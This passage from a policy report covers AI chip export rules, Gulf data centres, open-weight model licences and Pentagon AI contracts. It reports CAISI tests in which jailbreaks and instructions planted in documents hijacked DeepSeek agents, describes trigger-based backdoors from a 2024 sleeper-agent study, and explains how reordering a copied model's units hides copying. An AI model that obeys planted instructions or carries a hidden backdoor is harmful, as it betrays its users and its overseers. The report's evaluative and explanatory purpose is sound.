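That gives Microsoft a remedy outside the UAE's courts, but arbitration takes months, ends in a payment and would do little about weights that someone had already copied. Having its own staff run the cloud is a more practical protection, because Microsoft can lock out a customer without going to a tribunal.

Microsoft still needed export licences. It disclosed in November 2025 that the Biden administration had let it ship the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. By the measure BIS uses, those 60,400 are equivalent to about 19,000 of the newer H100. Since July 2026 Microsoft has needed no licence for such chips. Khaleej Times puts Microsoft's spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029.

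xAI and Humain announced in November 2025 that they would develop a data centre of more than 500 MW in Saudi Arabia. Humain would also offer xAI's Grok models across the kingdom. The chips the Commerce Department approved for Humain that month would fill about a seventh of the site.

xAI has a weaker position there than in the UAE. Its standing permission covers the UAE only, and the July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia. The Saudi side holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and which "may be ephemeral", as Park told EnterpriseAM. She thinks the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner helped it, as did the export control officer whom BIS keeps there to work with local authorities. An American developer could find its Saudi site short of chips because of something Humain had done, or simply because relations between the two governments had cooled.

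### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made a Gulf site on the scale of Stargate UAE very difficult to build. Under the rule, the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could ordinarily import only the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027.

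American cloud companies could have exceeded that limit if BIS had approved their security. They would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing capacity in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. Oracle would have needed the equivalent of about 7.1 million chips worldwide (500,000 ÷ 0.07) to put 500,000 in Abu Dhabi.

The rule also created an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exemption for open-weight models. The largest models of 2025 would probably have been well above that threshold. A developer would have needed US authorisation, with security conditions attached, to store their weights in the UAE.

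None of this took effect in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Earlier licence requirements remained in force. Just before the next change, they covered about 40 countries, as well as companies from China and other embargoed countries anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

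BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule that mainly covers who uses the chips after delivery. A data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence for advanced chips if it gives companies from China, Macau or an embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

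A limit of 750 chips is low for a commercial cloud but still useful to a developer. In a year, that many chips provide about 6.6 million chip-hours. A Chinese company could train a model like Switzerland's Apertus within the limit in about eight months, but one of the largest models would take more than 50 years.

The rule covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters must tell recipients about this and keep records of foreign data centres' checks on their customers. Sites that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting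 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

American operators are not exempt. Oracle, for example, would need permission to rent spare capacity in Abu Dhabi to a large Chinese company. BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it the power to regulate such sales, but Congress has not passed one.

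Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control on model weights disappeared with the Diffusion Rule. OpenAI therefore no longer faces a general licence requirement for moving its best models' weights to Abu Dhabi. The department can still act against particular models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, and it may have attached conditions on weights to unpublished licences. Otherwise, the developer seems to decide whether to move its weights abroad.

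### Attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, hitting two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it helped American military intelligence. Six months after the attacks, AWS said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones.

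In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target, with a map of the site next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from September on how the UAE responded. Six unnamed people told Reuters that planners wanted to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country. Some would be underground, and the most sensitive military work might go inside mountains. The planners were also discussing blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

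Ordinary site security is meant for intruders on the ground and does not help much against missiles. Consultants cited by EnterpriseAM put fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs, which would be $1.5 billion for a $30 billion project. Air defence depends on the host state and its allies, so a developer cannot buy it from its landlord as it buys cooling.

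Splitting the campus makes it harder to destroy but less useful for some jobs. Developers can answer users' questions from many sites, because each request needs only a few machines. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, which is one reason companies build such big clusters. More sites may also mean more copies of the weights to guard. Splitting the campus would not help with export controls, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres when it applies its limit on Chinese customers.

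A developer can prepare for the loss of a site more easily than the host state can. If OpenAI keeps copies of its weights elsewhere, it would lose computing capacity in a strike but not the model. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla told EnterpriseAM that a big cloud company can move work to its data centres in other countries, but a government running its own services often has nowhere to move them. One proposed solution is a "digital embassy", a small data centre abroad that runs under the laws of the state that owns it. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in one in Luxembourg. No Gulf state has one yet.

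Data centre construction in the region has continued despite the war, with about 1 GW of capacity in place and another 2.2 GW being built. The UAE's alliance with the United States made its data centres a target, but it also made chips easier to import. The July rule cites Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for giving the country better access to them.

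### Are the deals worth the risk?

Supporters of building in the UAE point first to its electricity supply. The planned campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to Zanon, and few places would offer that much to one project. Gulf governments can also pay for construction without waiting for bank loans. According to Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*, OpenAI has argued that a site there could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population.

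The political argument is that Gulf states will build AI systems anyway, so the United States is better off if they use American rather than Chinese chips and models. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute described the result to EnterpriseAM as "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). He doubted that even a change of control in Congress would undo it.

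If the Gulf states have no good alternative to Nvidia, as seems true for training today, the United States could ask for stricter conditions without losing them to Huawei. If they do have one, the deals rely too heavily on the threat to withhold chips. Supporters of the deals can reply that the alternatives will get better as Chinese chips improve, and that a country that already has American data centres is less likely to switch. That is plausible, but it is a stronger reason to sell some chips than to sell an unlimited number.

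Critics worry about diversion, in which chips or computing time reach users the United States wants to exclude. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, answered in May 2025 that server racks weigh about two tons and an inspector can simply count them. Counting works well against smuggling from a large, known site, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same racks over the internet through a subsidiary, which is the problem the November rule is meant to solve. G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, but Park notes that other Emirati funds still invest in China. Checking who owns a customer is much harder than counting racks, and BIS relies heavily on the data centres to check.

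Theft of the weights is a different danger, because a thief can copy them without removing any hardware. Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. A host government would have advantages that a foreign hacker lacks, such as access to the building and power over the local staff. But stealing from a tenant would put its supply of American chips at risk, which is a strong reason not to do it if the government expects to be caught. OpenAI would be safest keeping its most capable models in the United States. However, customers in the region will want those models, and running them locally is much of the reason for building there.

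The UAE can gain influence over a developer through commercial ties, without stealing anything. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). The Emirati state and companies close to it would then be OpenAI's landlord, customer and a source of its capital.

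Suppose an Emirati ministry wanted to use OpenAI's models to monitor residents, and OpenAI refused. The government could put pressure on OpenAI without switching off the data centre. It could delay the next building permit or let a contract lapse, and Emirati funds could decline to invest in OpenAI's next funding round. OpenAI could move users' requests to sites in other countries if it had spare machines there. Replacing 200 MW, which is less than Anthropic leases at Colossus 1 alone, would be easier than replacing a full gigawatt. The UAE's dependence on American chips might restrain it, but only if the US government cared enough about the dispute to threaten the supply.

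## Building on model weights from another developer or country

A developer that downloads another company's weights has its own copy and can run it on any machines that are large enough, whereas a developer that rents computing capacity in Abu Dhabi loses it if the provider shuts it off. The developer using downloaded weights still has to follow the licence and may want the next version, and either company's government can interfere with the licence or with access to new versions.

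### What a download includes

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Webster and Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*. A developer with a copy can run K3 on its own servers, so its customers' data never reaches Moonshot. It can also fine-tune K3, by training it further on examples of a particular kind of work, or distil it, by training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Developers can distil a rented model too, but those with the weights can also see the probability that the large model gives to every possible next word fragment. Companies selling access rarely provide these probabilities in full.

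Running K3 is expensive. Holding the weights alone takes 20 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cites analysts who expect few customers to run the model themselves. Most will rent it from a cloud company that has downloaded it, and Moonshot wrote its licence with those companies in mind.

A developer that downloads another developer's model weights does not get the training data. *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) makes this point about Muse Glimmer, which Meta released as weights only. Without the data, the developer can't check what the model learned from, or retrain it without a source they distrust. The developer also has no right to support or later versions. Under the MIT, Kimi and Llama licences, the model comes "as is", so a developer that finds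 a flaw has to fix it at its own expense.

A copied model can run without any connection to its original developer, so the developer may never find out that a user has broken the licence. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because their values come from a training process rather than a person. A licence therefore mainly restrains companies with assets, customers and a reputation to lose.

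### What the licences require

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, releases its V4-Pro model under this licence. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* adds a few duties for anyone who passes the work on. Moonshot AI and Meta wrote their own terms. Moonshot's are in its *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 and in the licence on its *Kimi-K3* download page, and Meta's are in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

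| Licence | Duties when passing the model on | Extra terms for large companies | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | None | None, but suing over patents in the work ends the user's patent licence |
| Kimi K2 | As MIT | Show "Kimi K2" in any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
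| Kimi K3 | As MIT | Show "Kimi K3" above the same thresholds; sign a separate agreement if the group sells access to models and has over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Obey the law |
| Llama 4 | Include the licence, show "Built with Llama", begin the names of derived models with "Llama" | Get Meta's permission if the group had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out | Obey the law and Meta's use policy |

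The terms of the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses are the same for Amazon as for a student. Kimi K2's license requires products with very many users or high revenue to display the model's name. Complying costs a large company almost nothing, but it is awkward for one that wants to present the model as its own work.

The K3 licence can cost far more. The separate agreement depends on what business the company is in and how large the whole group is, as these cases show:

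- A bank with $50 billion in revenue that uses K3 only for its own staff owes nothing, because the licence exempts internal use.
- A startup that earns $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to K3, is below the threshold.
- A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3, because all its revenue counts.
- A developer of similar size that sells access to its own models, and wants K3 only inside a consumer app, also needs one. Once a group runs such a business, the clause covers "any commercial purpose".

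The second and third examples come from Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), which also reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low" because almost every American cloud platform exceeds it.

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to Reuters. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on access to data or on how to audit usage. Moonshot cannot tell from a download how much customers use the model, but an audit would show this.

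Meta's 700 million threshold affects only a handful of companies. It also applies on a single date, so a company that grows past it later keeps its rights. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) affects many more companies. It forbids military and espionage work and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Meta has exempted American national security agencies and their contractors, but other developers that want defence customers would also need an exemption. The policy also denies companies based in the EU the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The startup in Lyon could use a product that someone else had built on such a model, but could not build one itself.

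Meta can end the Llama licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Kimi licences have no such clause and do not name a court for disputes.

Developers are now more likely to put conditions on their largest models than on small ones. According to Huxiu, Alibaba added a revenue threshold to the license for Qwen3.8-Max but kept the Apache 2.0 license for a much smaller version. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta chose Apache 2.0 for the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. A developer that starts with a free small model may therefore face new terms when it needs a larger one.

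### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor is a coding tool made by Anysphere, an American company. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging program on a local machine and saw the underlying model's name in plain text.

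Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from that base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base, which is a substantial addition, though this ratio doesn't show which part contributed more to the result.

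K2.5's licence had the same display rule as K2's, as cozypet notes in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, or about $83 million a month, four times the threshold. Yet its interface showed only the name Composer 2, which appears to breach the rule. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Moonshot said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The companies have not published that agreement, which may have replaced the display rule. A co-founder of Cursor admitted that the launch announcement should have mentioned Kimi.

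SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. In November two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Cursor planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Replacing Moonshot's Kimi would mean repeating much of Cursor's own training on a different base, an expense it could not recover. But Moonshot cannot force Cursor to move quickly, because Cursor can keep using the weights it already has. Moving to Kimi K3 would be harder than staying on K2.5, because SpaceX sells access to its own Grok models and the K3 licence would therefore require an agreement with Moonshot. The K2.5 licence required only a label.

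### South Korea's national model competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The teams were to receive processors and other help. In return they proposed to release models that other companies could use commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). TeckNexus' *South Korea Sovereign AI Strategy* puts the support at 530 billion won (about $390 million). The ministry planned to review progress every six months and drop the weakest teams until two remained.

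The models also had to be Korean in origin. A team could use open-source software and designs, but it had to show that it had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data, according to The Asia Business Daily. Composer 2 would not have qualified, however much training Cursor had added.

In January 2026, critics pointed out that Naver's model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that the language part of a model can process. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that Naver acknowledged using it. In its defence, Naver said it had its own encoder.

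The ministry announced the results on 15 January. LG AI Research came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also went through. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver scored in the top four, but the ministry disqualified it for using Qwen's encoder weights unchanged. Officials had meant to drop only one team, according to Venture Square, and they opened a further call to fill the gap. Naver accepted the decision and said it was not considering another bid.

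Naver's dependence on Alibaba was slight in one respect, because it already had the encoder and could keep using it whatever Alibaba did next. An encoder is also usually a small part of a model this size. The ministry's decision was easier to justify if the aim was to build skills in Korea, since a team that borrows a component doesn't show that it can make or repair one. Naver could have avoided the problem by submitting its own encoder, if that was good enough. Under the rule, public money paid for some work that free weights would have made unnecessary.

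### How to tell whether one model comes from another

Fynn caught Cursor through a name that a more careful company would have removed from its traffic. If both sets of weights are public, as with Naver and Qwen, anyone can compare them directly.

A common measure is cosine similarity. The tester multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the two lists' vector lengths. The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated and centred on zero. For unrelated lists of *n* numbers, chance typically produces a value of about 1/√*n*. A layer with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so chance would give about 0.00025, and a similarity of 0.9 would be very strong evidence of copying.

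The measure can mislead when the weights are not centred on zero. Many models contain small "normalisation" layers whose weights all start at 1. If those weights still average 1 after training, with a standard deviation of 0.2, two unrelated models would have a similarity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96 in these layers. Subtracting the average from each model's weights before comparing them brings the similarity down to about zero. A high uncorrected similarity in these layers alone is therefore weak evidence that one model was built from another.

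A developer can disguise a copied model by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the next layer to match. The model's answers stay the same, but a simple comparison of its weights with the original's will fail to detect the copying. A tester can undo this by pairing up the two models' units before comparing them. Long further training of the copy also makes the two models' weights less similar. A developer that did train its model from scratch can support that claim with saved versions from early in training, which are hard to fake convincingly.

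Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the new model learns from another model's answers and has weights of its own. Investigators have to look for mistakes and habits of phrasing that the two models share, or for suspicious accounts at the company that owns the original model. Shared phrasing proves little by itself, since a model can also pick it up from chatbot text on the internet. Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to train K3. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to Reuters.

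### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

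The largest gaps were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

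The hijacking result should worry a company like Cursor more than the jailbreak result. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals for a few thousand dollars in compute, according to a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). But an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page can harm the developer's own customers. Developers can reduce this danger by fine-tuning the model and limiting what the agent can access, so CAISI's figures describe the original model and not every product built on it.

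The results on performance and cost went out of date quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five areas. It judged the model about eight months behind the American leaders and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Digital Today. It also found DeepSeek cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

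The lag in a particular field can also be shorter than the eight-month average. The House report mentions an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to release generally.

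On political bias, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Tests like this can show bias because anyone can put the same questions to several models and compare the answers, but the size of the gap depends on the questions and the language. The bias matters much less in a coding tool than in one that answers pupils' questions about Taiwan. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so similar results from testers in other countries would make the comparison more convincing.

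Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 on prompts of the same kind. At that rate, a product that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation does not apply to a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only after a particular trigger. If the trigger is five words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities, which is too many to test.

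Backdoors of this kind are possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment does not show that any Chinese developer has done this, and CAISI's main findings concern ordinary weaknesses and censorship. A careful user would still review code written by another developer's model, whichever country the model came from.

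### What governments restrict

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products. The order also covers services that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). An American company that had fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights could lose its government customers even though its copy still worked. The department said that using DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China, an objection that applies more strongly to DeepSeek's own app than to weights on an American server. China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke them.

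Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) reports that the order leaves out the Pentagon, which already had its own ban, and does not affect purely commercial use. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a separate rule for some federal purchases that calls for disclosure of foreign government modifications to a model.

The House report recommends banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese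 AI use*. Either measure would rely on companies knowing and admitting which models they had built on. Customers may not be able to tell from a product's name, as Composer 2 shows.

Moonshot's new licence could make a wider ban easier. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government forbid a free download, since the law might treat the weights as exempt information. But a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, and the government could block it by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Cloud companies that sell K3 under such a contract would then have to stop, though a company running its own copy internally might be able to continue.

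China may also restrict supply. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the country's draft export controls cover models that meet certain technical thresholds, including training runs of 10^26 operations and sizes of two trillion parameters or more. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The rules were not final in October, and it was unclear how the thresholds would combine or when an export would need approval. The controls would not cover access over the internet. If China blocked the export of the next Kimi's weights, foreign developers could keep using K3, but they would have to rent access to its successor from a provider that could cut them off.

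## What defence and energy agencies supply to AI developers

American defence and energy agencies can offer a developer several things that no company sells, including briefings on secret military problems, permission to run models on classified networks, the national laboratories' scientific data, and federal land to build on. They also pay developers, although the publicly recorded sums are small.

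### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The awards were for developing AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, but it can spend far less. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, shows that the government had obligated, or legally committed, about $2 million when the agreement began in June 2025. The figure was the same in March 2026, by which time the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year to June 2027. Other records may show later payments. The companies presumably had reasons besides the money to sign, since at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX for compute,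 $200 million would last about five days and $2 million a little over an hour.

According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, all four of the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers contain the same "information sharing" provision, which covers the Pentagon's benchmark datasets and briefings. The datasets contain test problems for military tasks, so a developer can use them to measure whether a new version of its model is better at, for example, summarising intelligence reports. If a dataset is secret, the developer can only run the test on machines approved for secret material.

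The briefings are meant to inform the "development / release of technologies" and can cover the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A company that knows what the Pentagon intends to buy has an advantage over competitors that don't.

The companies agreed to provide model access and risk forecasts, take part in simulated crises, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading.

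Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how foreign adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use, so some of the intelligence goes from the company to the military.

OpenAI's role grew when it agreed to work on classified networks. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, its engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or field. The engineers learn what military users need, and the users come to rely on people who know one company's product, which could make it hard for either side to leave. OpenAI also said it would join a working group the Pentagon was planning with AI developers, cloud companies and its own officials.

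### Redactions and missing papers

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the papers, has posted them online. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality in redacting the descriptions of the deliverables that the Pentagon added later. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment.

The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This does not prove those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had released only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

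One of the documents the government released may not be the final version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, which includes a request for models with "minimal refusal rates" that OpenAI says it rejected. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted this within hours. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

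A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government signed some version of P00003 on 6 February. Outsiders cannot tell what they agreed until the Pentagon releases the final text.

### How an other transaction agreement works

Because the four agreements are other transaction agreements, they are largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook of standard clauses that governs most government purchases. The two sides can negotiate terms much as two companies would.

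| Matter | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement for a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | Full and open competition unless an exception applies | Competition as far as practicable |
| Complaints by losing bidders | Congress's audit office can review the award | The audit office normally reviews only whether the agency could use this kind of agreement |
| Price | Many suppliers must certify what their work costs | No general duty to certify costs |
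| Accounting | Federal cost accounting standards bind many large suppliers | The standards do not apply |
| Inventions | The government gets a licence to inventions it pays for | The two sides negotiate |
| Disputes | The supplier can appeal to a board or a federal court under a standard procedure | The agreement sets the procedure |

The difference is smaller for software that a company already sells to the public, because the ordinary rules exempt commercial products from several of these duties.

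The usual way to meet the conditions Congress attached to prototype agreements is to involve a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly a company that has not recently done defence work under the full accounting standards. OpenAI qualifies as one, although HigherGov's record also lists it as a large business. OpenAI did not have to bring in outside money or submit a plan for using subcontractors.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says that flexible agreements can attract companies that worry about losing intellectual property or having to set up a special accounting system for one customer. These agreements can also save time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. But GAO had previously found that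 flexible agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

The developer also gives up some protection, because it cannot fall back on the standard clauses if it forgets to negotiate its own. A small company may get worse terms than OpenAI would. But if the agency chose the developer competitively and the prototype works, the agency can award it a production contract without holding another competition. That may explain why companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars sign agreements that start at $2 million.

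### Getting onto classified networks

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 for secret data and Level 7 for the most sensitive classified material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. GenAI.mil, the platform on which Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots for everyday work, runs at Level 5. To work at the higher levels, a developer needs approval for itself, its staff and the system that runs the model.

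A company can apply for a facility clearance only if it needs classified material for a particular contract and a government agency or an already cleared company sponsors it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then looks at who owns and runs the company, and senior managers need clearances of their own. Foreign ownership can delay or prevent approval unless the company limits the investor's influence, for example by keeping the investor's representatives away from classified work. A developer that wants both Emirati capital and Pentagon contracts therefore has to be careful about the votes and board seats it offers Emirati investors.

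Security clearances for staff take longer to arrange than a software licence. Investigators check each person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and normally only US citizens qualify. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so some of the people who know a model best may be unable to see how it behaves on classified work.

An official responsible for the network must also authorise the system. Reviewers examine how the system stores data, who can log in, what it connects to and how its operators would respond to an attack. The developer has to install the model on approved machines, usually with a cloud company that already runs some, because it cannot just connect the classified network to its public service. A new version may need another review, so military users can have older models than the public.

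A developer can shorten this process by working through a partner that already has cleared staff and an approved system. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of defence work. The developer then depends on the partner for access and may learn less about what the users do.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them.

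Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have leading models of their own, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run the cloud systems on which many models depend. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public. An agency that wants to replace one model with another can therefore find good substitutes at only some of the eight.

It is also unclear how much the companies had agreed to. A Pentagon spokesperson said some were already on contract and others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcement included a promise that the companies would "provide resources" for deployment, but it gave no dates or payments and did not specify who would pay for the resources.

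In a letter to the defence secretary in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She asked whether the terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She complained that Congress had learned little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She also objected to the Pentagon citing 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in five months as evidence of success. That figure indicates demand but doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

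Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted more suppliers and a mix of open and proprietary models. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the agreements were overdue. She added that users with access to several models can compare answers and so learn more quickly where each model fails. She also wanted users to be trained against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

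### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

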